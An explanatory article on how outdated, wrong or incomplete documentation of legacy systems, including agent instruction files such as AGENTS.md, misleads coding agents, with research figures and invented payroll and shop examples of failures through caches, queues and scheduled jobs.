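# Coding agents and outdated or incomplete documentation of legacy systems

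## Legacy systems, their documentation and the agents that change them

A legacy system is software that an organisation still uses although the people who maintain it no longer fully know its original design. Banks, insurers and public administrations depend on such systems, many of them written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Programmers now delegate a growing share of changes to existing software to coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop, with little or no human help between steps. To change an unfamiliar system, an agent needs information about how it works. Some of this information comes from system documentation, which includes wikis, specifications, generated summaries and any other written description of the system. If the documentation is outdated, wrong or missing something the change depends on, the agent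 can write code that passes every check but fails weeks later in production, the live system that customers and staff use.

### Why the code alone does not explain an old system

When the people who wrote a legacy system leave, they take much of what a maintainer needs to know with them. Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026), in *Spec2COBOLRot*, describe COBOL code that has taken in decades of patches, new features and emergency fixes, often without matching updates to the documentation, while its developers retire. They measured 14 payroll programs from one real application. The median program ran to 4,660 lines. The longest ran to 28,387 and contained 1,678 GOTO statements, which jump to another point in the program and make its order of execution hard to follow. On average, the working part of a program never referred to about two thirds of its declared variables. Fourteen programs are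 too few to represent all COBOL, but they illustrate why such code is hard to understand. An unused variable may be a leftover or part of a record that another program reads, and a maintainer can't tell which from the program alone. Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, give 60-year-old banking code that nobody properly documented as an example of technical debt, the later work that shortcuts create.

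Old systems also tend to mix languages. A customer's address may start in a web form written in JavaScript, pass through a Java service and end in a COBOL program that identifies it only by its position, such as characters 41 to 80 of a line. Searching the COBOL code for the field's JavaScript name would then find nothing. Tools that trace dependencies between parts of a program can miss some of them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ten such tools reported, on average, 77% of the dependencies in a body of test code.

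Some parts of a legacy system are never stored in the repository, where a team keeps its source code and the history of every change. An operator may have entered a setting directly on a production server years ago, or scheduled a program to run there, without anyone recording either in the repository. Programs also come to rely on behaviour that nobody guaranteed. For example, if a customer export has always been sorted by account number, a program in another department may work only with sorted input. A programmer who removes the sort sees no sign of that program in the code. This is a hidden dependency, in which part of the running system relies on a piece of code or data, but the code being changed contains no visible reference to that part.

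Caches, queues and scheduled jobs produce many such dependencies, because each of them separates a cause from its effect in time.

A cache stores copied or precomputed data so that a system can run faster. A web shop, for example, may keep the day's prices in memory to avoid querying the database at every page view. The copies can remain after the code that wrote them has changed, so customers may still see a wrong price after a programmer has corrected the calculation.

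A queue stores messages that one program writes and another processes later. When a customer places an order, the shop's program may put a message in a queue, and a mail program reads it seconds or hours later and sends the confirmation. The two programs never call each other and share only the format of the message.

A scheduled job is a program that runs automatically at set times, such as a nightly or month-end batch run. If a job calculates a company's salaries on the 28th of each month, a mistake added to its code on the 1st can go unnoticed for almost four weeks.

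### How a coding agent works

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model only takes in and produces text, and the program around it, the harness, supplies its context and runs its commands. The harness first sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a request in a fixed format to search for a word, open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, in some configurations only after a person has approved it, then adds the result to the session record and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete.

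An agent typically starts a task by loading its standing instructions, then searches the repository, reads some of the files it finds, plans, edits, runs the tests and reports to the user. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, groups these steps into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results) and says that the phases blend into one another. For instance, the agent goes back to reading after a failed test. OpenAI has reported that its agent Codex regularly works on a single task for more than six hours, often while the staff sleep.

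Two properties of this arrangement make written descriptions important. The first is the limited context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Instructions, the task, source files and command output all share this window, and a large project does not fit. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fact needed for an edit can reach the model either through the recent context or through training. Training may well cover a popular public library, but it is unlikely to cover one company's payroll rules. Nearly everything about those rules therefore has to come through the context, which loses older material as new material arrives. The second property, which the paper also points out, is that facts in a repository are not marked as current or outdated. A document and a line of old code can give different versions of the same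 fact, with nothing to show which is current.

The other property, as Ghimire and Damian describe it, is that an agent starts every session without memory of the project. A new employee learns the system over weeks by reading code and questioning colleagues, but someone has to give an agent whatever it cannot gather from the code again each session. Teams provide this information in instruction files, which some studies call context files. These are text files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads at the start of every session. A typical one lists the main folders, the commands that build and test the software, and rules such as which parts of the code may use which others.

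Instruction files for coding agents have become common. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 and found such files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements were rules and three in ten were descriptions. Developers now appear to describe the layout of their projects more often for agents than for people. Ghimire and Damian counted 41,090 statements about where files and folders are in the instruction files of 3,227 projects, and 1,857 in the same projects' READMEs, the introductory pages for human visitors.

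Agents write some of these instructions. Several tools have a command that tells the agent to draft an instruction file from the repository, and Zarzycki found the signature of such a command in 15.8% of the projects with instructions. This figure is rough, because some tools leave no signature and people may have rewritten the text afterwards. Four in five sets of instructions had changed at least once.

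Agents depend less on documentation for facts that the code contains, because they can often check those facts against the code with little effort. But if a timetable is on a server that the agent cannot access, the document may be the agent's only source. For an old system, such facts are often the ones that matter most. Longer documents are not an obvious remedy. When OpenAI put all its guidance for Codex into one large AGENTS.md, the file crowded out the task, the code and the relevant documentation.

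### How widely agents work on existing code

The best count for existing projects comes from a second study by the same French group, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). In early April 2026 the group searched 127,670 established GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as instruction files and signatures on changes, and estimated that 26.5% to 32.9% had used an agent. Among 12,794 projects begun after late August 2025, the estimate was 71.8% to 76.2%. Use in established projects has grown quickly. The group's earlier estimates for GitHub projects were 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025 (*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, 2026) and 22.2% to 28.7% in February 2026 (*Agentic Much?*).

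Counting only traces in files, Robbes and colleagues found that agents were less common in older established projects but more common in larger ones. They found agents in 29% of the youngest tenth and 11% of the oldest tenth, which had existed for about eleven years or more. By amount of code, the share rose from 8% in the smallest tenth to 20% in the largest. Agents had visibly helped with more than 20% of recent commits (a commit is one recorded set of changes) in only about a fifth of the established projects with agent files, compared with about two fifths of the new projects. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories and found a similar split between projects that took up agents at their start and those that did so after years of development.

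All of these counts are probably low, because developers can turn off the signature that an agent leaves on its work. They also cover mostly public code, which rarely includes payroll or banking systems of the kind that Espinasse and colleagues studied. Surveys reach people who work on private code, but their estimates of agent use differ. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents. In an April 2026 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), 37% of respondents used agents daily at work, up from 14% in 2025; among developers alone the figure was 40%. Different samples and questions may explain much of the gap. Neither figure separates work on old systems from work on new ones, so the share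 of legacy maintenance that agents now do is unknown, but the GitHub counts do show that agents are used well beyond new projects.

### Three faults of documentation, and their path into production

A description can fail an agent in three ways. The payroll system of an imaginary company can illustrate all of them.

A stale description was true when written but became false when the system changed. For example, a company's wiki lists one nightly program as the only one that writes to the salary table. This was correct in 2019, but in 2023 another team added a second program that writes to the table, and nobody updated the page.

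A description can also be wrong from the start. For example, an AI system might summarize a repository and list the field "old_rate" as unused because no file in the repository refers to it, even though a month-end job on a separate server reads that field.

An incomplete description omits a fact that a change depends on, though every sentence in it may be true. The company's specification, for example, describes the salary table correctly but leaves out the staff portal, which keeps a cached copy of the table.

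Stale statements, statements that were wrong from the start, and omissions have to be found in different ways. A repository's history can expose a stale statement because it records the change that made the statement false, but it contains no such change for a statement that was always wrong. Ghimire and Damian distinguished the two by replaying each project's history, and they judged about 2% of statements about file locations to be real errors of either kind. Their method starts from what a documentation file contains, so it cannot count omissions. Finding an omission requires learning the missing fact from another source.

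Any of the three faults can introduce an error that passes from the document into the agent's plan and the code change, then through the checks into production. Suppose the imaginary company asks an agent to tidy up the salary table. The agent loads the generated summary, which lists "old_rate" as unused, and includes deleting the field in its plan. It makes the edit, and a search of the repository finds no remaining references. The tests pass because none of them runs the month-end job, and a human reviewer who reads the same summary approves the change. On the 28th, the job either stops with an error or treats the missing rate as zero and pays people the wrong amount.

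Someone could have caught the mistake at each step, by comparing the summary with the server's schedule, questioning the deletion in the plan, or running the month-end job against a copy of the data. Once the damage is done, investigators have to trace it back to its source, as with an incident at Amazon that led back to an internal wiki. By then the agent's session has ended, and unless the harness saved a record of it, there is no evidence connecting the failed payment run to one line in a summary.

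## How documentation of an old system comes to be wrong

The entry for "old_rate" in the imaginary payroll system was already wrong when an AI system generated it, while the wiki page about the nightly program was correct in 2019 and became outdated in 2023. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in real projects, though mostly in public software and only occasionally in COBOL.

Language models now write a good deal of documentation. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which about 31% of developers rely heavily on AI to document code. This is attractive for legacy systems because the people who could have written the documentation have often left.

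### From source code to a page of documentation

A large system does not fit into a model's context window, so programs that generate documentation work in stages, and facts can get lost at each one. The programs parse the code to find its parts and the links between them, divide the parts into groups small enough for a model to read, have the model summarise each group, and merge the summaries into pages about larger modules and finally the whole system. CodeWiki, an open-source generator from the Vietnamese company FPT Software, does this for seven programming languages. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for COBOL, tried on 14 open-source projects.

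Parsing turns the text of a program into a tree of its grammatical parts. CodeWiki extracts functions, classes and modules from these trees, along with the calls, imports, inheritance and shared attributes that connect them. It then reduces these connections to a single relation, "depends on", so that the same procedure works for every language. The COBOL tool looks for statements that start another program (CALL and LINK) or run a named block of code, called a paragraph, within the same program (PERFORM and GO TO). Links that run through a cache, a queue or a schedule often have no such statement, so parsing leaves them out of the resulting map.

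A parser also recovers more from some languages than from others. In a test of how well its generated pages covered each project's official documentation, CodeWiki averaged 79% for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects but 53% for C and C++ projects. Hoang and colleagues attribute the lower score to pointers, manual memory management and templates, which their analysis handles poorly.

When CodeWiki groups components into modules, it gives the model only their identifiers, not their code, to keep the input short. The grouping therefore depends on names and on the links that the parser found, and names in old code can be misleading. A routine that began as a tax calculation and now also updates pensions could easily end up on the tax page, where nobody who works on pensions would look for it.

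Splitting does particular damage in COBOL because a program declares its fields in the data division, with their format, length and starting value, and puts the instructions that use them in the procedure division. If a tool passes only a section of instructions to a model, the model doesn't see the declarations. *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short program that reports on a migration project. Its instructions divide the number of converted modules by the total and compare the result with a threshold. The data division holds the values, which are 18 converted modules out of 24 and a threshold of 0.80. A reader who has both parts can work out that the rate is 0.75 and that the program will call for more conversions. From the instructions alone, a model can only write that the program compares a rate with a threshold.

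Lin and colleagues also measured how much worse summaries of COBOL code are without the relevant declarations. Engineers with more than ten years of COBOL experience wrote and reviewed reference summaries for 120 sections of public code, and the researchers trained versions of one small model on different inputs. They scored the results with METEOR, which measures how closely a text's words match those of a reference. Summaries from the instructions alone scored 14.9 out of 100. The score was 17.3 with the relevant declarations, 19.1 with a plain-English explanation of each field instead, and 20.1 with both. The ranking is informative, but the low scores mean little because two correct summaries can use different words. Even the full method can lack declarations, because COBOL programs often take them from copybooks, files that several programs share, and the tool did not try to infer the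 contents of unavailable copybooks.

The summaries themselves leave things out, partly because tools limit their length. Lei and colleagues capped the explanation of a function at 75 words, after finding that a limit of 50 often cut the text off and limits of 100 and 200 led to repetition. Two of them then compared 54 explanations with the original programmers' comments above the code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanations averaged 0.995 for describing the code without inventing anything, but only 0.77 for covering the content of the comment. The model seems more likely to have described the operations in the code and missed some of what the programmer had thought worth noting than to have run out of space, because the comments in the reference set had a median length of ten words.

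*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 8 summaries of COBOL code from a demonstration credit-card system, or 27% of the summaries in its results. Three summaries left out what the program does when a file operation fails, three left out branches for unusual cases, and two described data validation incompletely. In another example, the summary was vague. It stated that a routine generates reports, when the routine generates three different reports with different selection criteria. Anyone changing such a routine needs these details to do it safely.

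Merging explanations loses more information because the model no longer reads the code. To explain a long COBOL file, the tool by Lei and colleagues gives the model explanations of the functions and a list of which function calls which. To explain the whole project, it gives the model the explanations of the files. CodeWiki similarly builds its pages about larger modules from the pages about their parts. An error in the explanation of one function can therefore be repeated in the explanation of the file and then in the overview.

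An overview can also miss a purpose that isn't evident from any single file. One of the 14 COBOL projects, zECS, is a caching service according to its README, but all its COBOL files handle web requests, and the generated overview did not identify it as a cache. An agent that relied on this overview would not learn that other systems may keep the data zECS serves. zECS was an exception, as two reviewers judged that 10 of 11 overviews conveyed the functions in the README, and the overview of a health-care project was more specific than its README.

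In these tests models left out facts more often than they made them up, but an omission can turn into a false statement. If a model finds no use of a field, it can correctly report only that the files it read don't use it. Under a tight word limit, this is easily shortened to "unused", which is a claim about the whole system. Models also misread code. Colombo and colleagues describe a summary in which a model misinterpreted nested PERFORM statements and therefore the order in which the program runs.

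The COBOL tool used models from 2024, one of which could process only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Current models can process far more code at once and probably misread less of it, but no model can recover a fact that isn't in the files it receives.

### Grading a summary when no correct one exists

To count the errors in a summary, someone has to know what a correct one would contain. Often nobody knows this for legacy code, which is why the organisation wants a summary. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, each of which limits what readers can conclude from their scores.

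Lei and colleagues built their reference set from comments by the original developers. They extracted 2,316 functions from their projects but kept only the 243 whose comments two reviewers agreed explained the function correctly. Their results therefore describe the tool's performance only on well-documented functions. Undocumented functions may be harder to explain, but the test did not include them.

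Hoang and colleagues used the official documentation of seven open-source projects as their standard. Models turned it into lists of requirements, and three models then judged whether the generated pages met each one. CodeWiki averaged 68.8%, against 64.1% for DeepWiki, a commercial product. By simple count, CodeWiki met 375 of 486 requirements. These scores measure coverage, so they don't fall when the generated pages make a false statement about a subject outside the official documentation, or when both the official and the generated pages leave out a dependency. The researchers also acknowledge that people have not comprehensively verified the lists.

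Using a model to judge documentation adds further uncertainty. When Lei and colleagues used one to compare the health-care overview with the README, it rated the README higher, while human reviewers preferred the overview for its concrete detail. The researchers suspect that the model was biased towards abstract descriptions, which would be a drawback in judging legacy documentation.

Colombo and colleagues, who worked with the IT company Infosys, tried to score summaries of COBOL code without a reference. Three different models summarise the same piece of code, and a further model compares two of the summaries with the third. Each comparison produces a verdict and a score from 0 to 10. The method averages the two scores, counting a disagreement as zero. It then combines the average with a measure of how predictable the wording was to the model that wrote it, on the theory that a summary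 with less predictable wording is more likely to be wrong. This gives a confidence score. Another model reads the code and the summary and rates how much of the code the summary covers, and the method multiplies the confidence score by that rating. A summary with a confidence of 8.5 and a coverage of 4 out of 10 scores 3.4.

The design also applies an extra deduction when both comparisons end in disagreement. As defined, this deduction has no effect, because the average is then already zero and the score cannot fall below zero.

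In the test, experts with more than 15 years of mainframe experience accepted 16 of 17 summaries with high scores, 6 of 10 with middling scores and none of 3 with low scores. This is thin evidence that the scores sort summaries usefully. The paper gives the sample as 100 pieces of code, but the results add up to 30. The researchers used only one summarising model, so they never tested the comparison between models, which is central to the idea. At least one published score also doesn't match the formula, since the values given for one routine yield about 0.7 and the paper reports 5.5.

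A larger problem would remain even if the method worked as intended. Colombo and colleagues concede that it cannot catch an error that all the models share. Three models that read the same repository will all conclude that "old_rate" is unused, even if the month-end job on another server uses it.

### Meta's attempt to write down what its engineers knew

In 2026 Meta described a project aimed at the knowledge that ordinary documentation lacks. The company had used coding agents on one of its data-processing pipelines, which has more than 4,100 files in three languages. The agents often produced code that compiled but was subtly wrong. For example, two configuration modes used different names for the same operation, and swapping the names gave wrong output without any error. Dozens of values were labeled "deprecated", but nobody could remove them because other software still had to read data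 containing them.

Meta ran more than 50 specialised agent tasks on the pipeline in one session. Two agents mapped the code. Eleven then read every file and answered five questions about each module: what it configures, how people usually modify it, which hidden patterns make builds fail, which other modules it depends on, and what undocumented knowledge its code comments contain. Other agents wrote up the answers, criticised them in three rounds, corrected them and filled gaps. The agents produced 59 instruction files of 25 to 35 lines each, which included more than 50 previously undocumented patterns. According to Meta, the most valuable patterns came from the question about code comments.

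The company reports that the share of modules with such a guide rose from about 5% to 100%, and the critics' average score from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. It also reports that every file path in the guides exists and that agents needed about 40% fewer tool calls on six test tasks.

These figures show that the guides are numerous, tidy and quick to use, but they are weaker evidence that the guides are right. A module counts as covered once it has a guide, however much the guide leaves out. The critics were themselves agents, and a guide can give a path that exists but describe it wrongly. Fewer tool calls mean that agents searched less, but Meta doesn't report how many changes were correct or incorrect before and after. The method as described also relies on reading files and includes no interviews with engineers, so it could find knowledge that had left a trace in code or comments, but not a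 setting that someone once made by hand on a server.

Even so, the project is the best public example of the approach, and the values labeled "deprecated" show why it is worth trying. An ordinary summary would probably have repeated the label, which could have led an agent to delete the values.

### Whether generated instruction files help

A description can be accurate and still be of no use to an agent. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a generated instruction file, a developer-written one, or none. It tested four combinations of agent and model, and each agent generated its files with the command its maker recommends. The tasks came from real GitHub issues, and a task counted as solved if all tests passed. Of these tasks, 300 came from 11 popular Python projects that had no instruction files of their own, and 138 came from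 12 less-known Python projects that had developer-written files.

Generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the less-known ones, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4%, which could also be chance (p = 0.21). The only statistically significant difference in success rate was between the two kinds of file, and it favoured the developers' files (p = 0.038). The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files made a task 20% to 23% more expensive on average, and developers' files up to 19%.

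The session records may explain this. Nearly all the generated files contained an overview of the repository, except those from the smallest OpenAI model, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Agents did follow instructions, using the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Since agents follow correct instructions this readily, they would probably follow wrong ones too.

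Meta objected that a guide to a popular project such as Django is redundant because models already know the project from training, whereas their training doesn't cover a company's private pipeline. The objection is reasonable for the popular projects, but it doesn't explain why generated files did no better on the 12 less-known ones. Those were still public Python projects, however, and Gloaguen and colleagues note that models know Python and its tools well. An undocumented COBOL system is further from training data than anything in their test. Six tasks at one company, without a measure of correctness, do not settle the question for such systems either.

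Other evidence is mixed. Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which AGENTS.md files shortened agents' running time and reduced their output, which conflicts with the higher costs above. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, lists the study by Gloaguen and colleagues and a later experiment, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), under null or conflicting results. All of this work measured the files' effect on tasks with tests and did not check whether the generated files were true. A file that wrongly calls a field unused does no harm on those tasks unless one of them touches that field.

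### How true statements become false

Documentation that was right at first stops matching the code because, unlike code, it is never run. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, point out that compilers and automated tests exercise code continually, while people update documentation by hand and often incompletely. If a programmer deletes a function that other code still calls, the program usually fails soon afterwards, but a wiki page that still describes the function causes no error. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated.

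To find out whether instruction files also go out of date, Treude and Baltes took a checker that other researchers had built for READMEs and wikis and ran it on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, file, library or other piece of code. It then searches for each name in two versions of the source code, the one from when the instruction file first appeared and the current one. A name found only in the earlier version counts as stale. By this measure, 82 repositories (23.0%) had at least one stale reference. For example, the instruction file in the repository of rolldown, a tool for packaging JavaScript, pointed to a file that no longer existed at that path.

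The figure is rough, as its authors stress. When one of them inspected 50 of the stale references by hand, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear, so the true share could be lower. It could also be higher, because the checker ignores names added to the file after its first version. The median affected repository had only one stale reference. In total, 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) were stale.

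Ghimire and Damian found a similarly low error rate per statement with a different method. Their program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 files and folders that instruction files mentioned. They checked a sample of 180 of the missing paths by hand, and only 42% were real errors. The rest were mostly examples, placeholders or paths outside the repository. This leaves an estimated error rate of 2.2%.

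About 56% of the real errors were present from the start. Some writers used a file's old name after it was renamed, others described a folder that the team planned but never built, and some paths seem to be invented. Files that showed a visible trace of an agent when first added to the repository did no worse than others on the unadjusted count (4.9% of paths missing, against 5.5%).

The remaining errors were statements that had gone stale, often quickly. Where the date of the path's removal was known, the median time between writing the statement and removing the path was 20 days. Developers or their agents had fixed 61% of all stale statements by the end of the study, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. Those they missed then tended to stay uncorrected. But the study followed the typical statement for less than two months, so it cannot show what happens to a description over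 twenty years.

An error rate of 2.2% sounds harmless, but a project's instructions contain many statements. Ghimire and Damian found about 12.7 paths per project on average. Suppose that a project has 12, and that each has a 2.2% chance of being wrong regardless of the others. The chance that all of them are right is 0.978 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 77%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

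$$1 - 0.978^{12} \approx 0.23$$

or about 23%. The match with the 23.0% of Treude and Baltes is a coincidence. Their figure covers many kinds of names, includes false alarms and leaves out names that were wrong from the start, while the 2.2% covers only paths, excludes false alarms and includes paths that never existed. The calculation illustrates how a low rate per statement can go with a high rate per repository, and it does not show that the two studies agree.

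It also overstates the risk somewhat, because real errors cluster in some repositories and are absent from others. The 356 repositories had about 51 checked references each. If 1.27% of these went stale independently, about 48% of repositories would contain at least one, roughly twice the share that Treude and Baltes observed.

### Files that nobody edits and rules that nobody follows

Many teams write an instruction file once and leave it alone. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch et al., 2026) studied 441 company repositories, 196 of which had adopted such files or similar AI configuration. In 73.8% of cases, developers committed the file once and never modified it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents tend to follow an outdated file even where the code contradicts it.

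Studies of public projects give lower figures. Ghimire and Damian found that 38% of files had never changed after creation, and *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers had modified 67% of Claude Code's instruction files in more than one commit. Company teams may maintain such files less than the developers of well-known open-source projects do. The files' age also affects these figures. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 files had only one commit, but half of those files were no more than about four months old and had had little time to change.

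An unedited file may still be accurate, but the project around it usually keeps changing. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) identifies 24 AGENTS.md files with a single commit, and all 24 projects had continued to change after the file was added.

Rules in instruction files can also be wrong from the day they are written, which regular maintenance would not fix. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of these, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The true number of rules broken from the start is probably higher, because the checker missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that the code seemed to follow.

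One project, for example, forbids its business code to import a standard library for JSON data. The code imported it in 107 places when the rule appeared and still did at the end of the study. Another file forbids a library of interface components and states that the team is removing it. Violations of that rule had fallen from 132 to 74.

Such rules describe the system the team would like to have. They make sense as instructions for new code, and a colleague who knows about the migration will read them that way, but they are false as descriptions of the existing system. Most files do not mark the difference. An agent that reads the rule about JSON as a description could conclude that business code does not use the library, and so remove or replace it.

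### What nobody has measured

All these figures concern things a program can look up. Treude and Baltes used a checker that tests whether a word still occurs in the source code. Ghimire and Damian checked whether a path exists and whether one file imports another. They counted only import statements, so they missed anything a program loads while it runs. Even with these narrow checks, they could check only 176 of the 357 sentences in which they found a dependency rule.

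The payroll wiki names one nightly program as the only one that writes to the salary table, but a second program has been writing to it since 2023. A tool that checks names, paths or imports would miss the error, because the first program's name still occurs in the code and its path is still correct. Treude and Baltes list drift in claims about behaviour and architecture among the kinds that nobody has yet adapted existing tools to detect in instruction files.

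The error rate for statements about how long a cache keeps a price, which program reads a queue or when a job runs is unknown, and there is some reason to expect it to be higher than the 2% rate for paths. A wrong path causes an error the first time an agent tries to open the file, and Ghimire and Damian suggest this is one reason documented paths are so well maintained. If a statement about a month-end job is wrong, no error appears until the end of the month.

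## Dependencies through caches, queues and scheduled jobs

If the documentation omits the program that reads a queue, an agent can search the whole repository and find no sign that the program exists.

### Why a search can find nothing

A search matches text in the files that the agent can open. It reveals a link between two programs only if the agent can open the files of both and searches for a name that appears in both.

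The other program is often in a different repository because another team maintains it. Even when both programs are in one repository, the full name they share may not appear in any file there. A program may build the name of a cache entry while it runs, by joining "price" to a product number, or read the name of a queue from a setting on the server.

A job's schedule may exist only in the settings of a scheduler, the program that starts jobs at set times. GitLab, which makes software for storing and testing code, runs background jobs with the tool Sidekiq. GitLab's *Sidekiq Compatibility across Updates* tells developers who retire a scheduled job to remove its scheduler entry as well as its code.

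Databases can contain code too, such as triggers, which run whenever a row changes. GitLab's *Backwards compatibility across updates* describes an incident during the move of a yes-or-no value to a new column. Servers running the old version still wrote to the old column, so a trigger copied each value to the new one. Updated servers wrote only to the new column, and the trigger then replaced their correct value with a wrong one. The application code looked right because the error arose only in combination with the trigger.

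Old data is even harder to find. When a program changes, the values that its earlier version wrote stay in the cache, queue or table, while the code needed to understand them is no longer in the current files. The repository's history still contains that code, but an agent has no particular reason to look there.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examined 55 published incidents at the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon and attributed 11 (20%) to mismatches between programs that each worked correctly. Cloud companies tend to publish only their worst incidents, so the 20% does not apply to failures in general. The 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours. In one, a deregistered Google monitor reported zero usage for the system that manages user IDs. Another system treated the zero as the expected load and cut the user-ID system's resources,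 which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. Zero was a valid number in both programs, so reading either one alone would have shown nothing wrong.

The researchers also studied 120 failures between seven open-source data systems. About half involved exchanging data, and in 82% of those the two systems disagreed about a property of the data, such as its name or structure, rather than about an operation on it. Such a property can usually be documented in one sentence.

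Engineers can also discover dependencies by watching programs run, but this method has gaps too. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) points out that tracing that relies on code built into each program has blind spots at legacy and third-party software, which produces no traces. A month-end job will not show up in a week's observations unless it runs that week.

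### An invented order system

An invented order system can show how these links fail. The company, its programs and all the figures are fictional.

An online kitchenware shop has a program that displays products and takes orders. The company's coding agent can open only that program's repository. The program caches prices for up to 24 hours. For every order, it puts a message in a queue, and a warehouse program from another repository reads the message so that staff can pack the goods. The shop program also saves the order in a database table. On the last day of each month, a job on a separate server reads this table and pays commission to websites that sent customers to the shop.

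The documentation describes the shop program correctly but omits the format of the cached prices, how many messages the queue can hold, and the commission job. A sentence on each could have prevented the resulting failures, if the agent had read it and acted on it.

### Cached prices in an old format

The cache stores prices as whole pence, so a pan that costs £19.99 has the entry 1999. The company asks its agent to switch the shop program to pounds. The agent changes every line that reads or writes a price, and the tests pass because they start with an empty cache. After the release, the new code reads the old entries left in the cache as pounds and offers the pan for £1,999.

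Each entry expires 24 hours after the program wrote it. If entries expire evenly over the day and nothing refreshes them early, the share still in pence *t* hours after the release is

$$1 - \frac{t}{24}$$

or three quarters after 6 hours and one quarter after 18. The error disappears by itself within a day, which makes it hard to investigate. A programmer who looks into a complaint the next morning may well see the correct price. A real cache may expire less evenly. If a nightly program loads all prices at 2 a.m., for example, every price stays wrong until the next load, and then they all come right together.

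Rolling back the release causes a new error, because the new version has written cache entries in pounds. The old code reads 19.99 as pence and sells the pan for 20p. This also happens during a gradual release, when servers running both versions share the cache. Customers will complain about a pan priced at £1,999, but they may buy one at 20p without reporting the error.

The missing sentence is "Cached prices are whole pence and remain for up to 24 hours." Knowing this, the agent could have given the new entries a different name, such as "price-pounds", so that neither version would read the other's entries.

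Many failures occur when one version of a program reads data written by another. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades of eight open-source distributed systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. In 63% of the failures, the two versions handled data in incompatible ways. Of these, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved network messages.

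In about two thirds of the disagreements, one version could not parse the other's data. In the rest, it parsed the data but mishandled it, as the shop program does with 1999, which is a valid number in either pence or pounds. Tang and colleagues mention the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, in which NASA used metric units and the spacecraft's builder used US customary ones.

A change that causes such a disagreement can look harmless. HDFS recorded each storage device's type as a number, the type's position in a list. When developers inserted a new type in the middle of the list, every later type moved down one place, so the same number could mean different types in the old and new versions. COBOL programs that identify a field by its position in a line have the same weakness.

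Developers who know about the old format can still convert it incorrectly. In 24 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers had written code to read the other version's data, but the code contained errors. Of the 112 failures whose reports gave usable version numbers, 70 were found only after release. All of these failures were in systems that expert developers maintained before coding agents existed. They show that the mechanism is real and often escapes testing, but we cannot estimate from them how often agents trigger it. The researchers also selected reports by the word "upgrade", so they may have missed failures that users described differently.

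*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) found 15 previously unknown errors of this type in current versions of Cassandra, HDFS and a third storage system, HBase. Four of them destroyed or corrupted data. The paper also attributes a Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025, which affected 1.4 million users, to mismatched data formats in two versions.

Even a short overlap between versions can cause failures. In another GitLab incident, updated servers stored a build setting in a new structure, while servers running the old version still treated it as a plain number. Users' builds received text containing two labeled 9s instead of the number 9, and some of them failed. The groups of servers took between 8 and 54 minutes to update, so the mismatch lasted 33 to 46 minutes. GitLab warns its developers that such mixed states can last for hours.

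### A cache that looks redundant

Giving the cached prices a new name has a side effect. Immediately after the release no entry has that name, so the cache is in effect empty and every request for a price goes to the database. Whether the database can cope depends on how much work the cache normally saves it. Suppose that the shop receives 10,000 price requests a second at busy times and that the cache answers 95% of them. The database then receives

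$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95) = 500$$

requests a second. With an empty cache it receives all 10,000, or 20 times as many. Even a drop in the cache's share from 95% to 90% would double the database's load.

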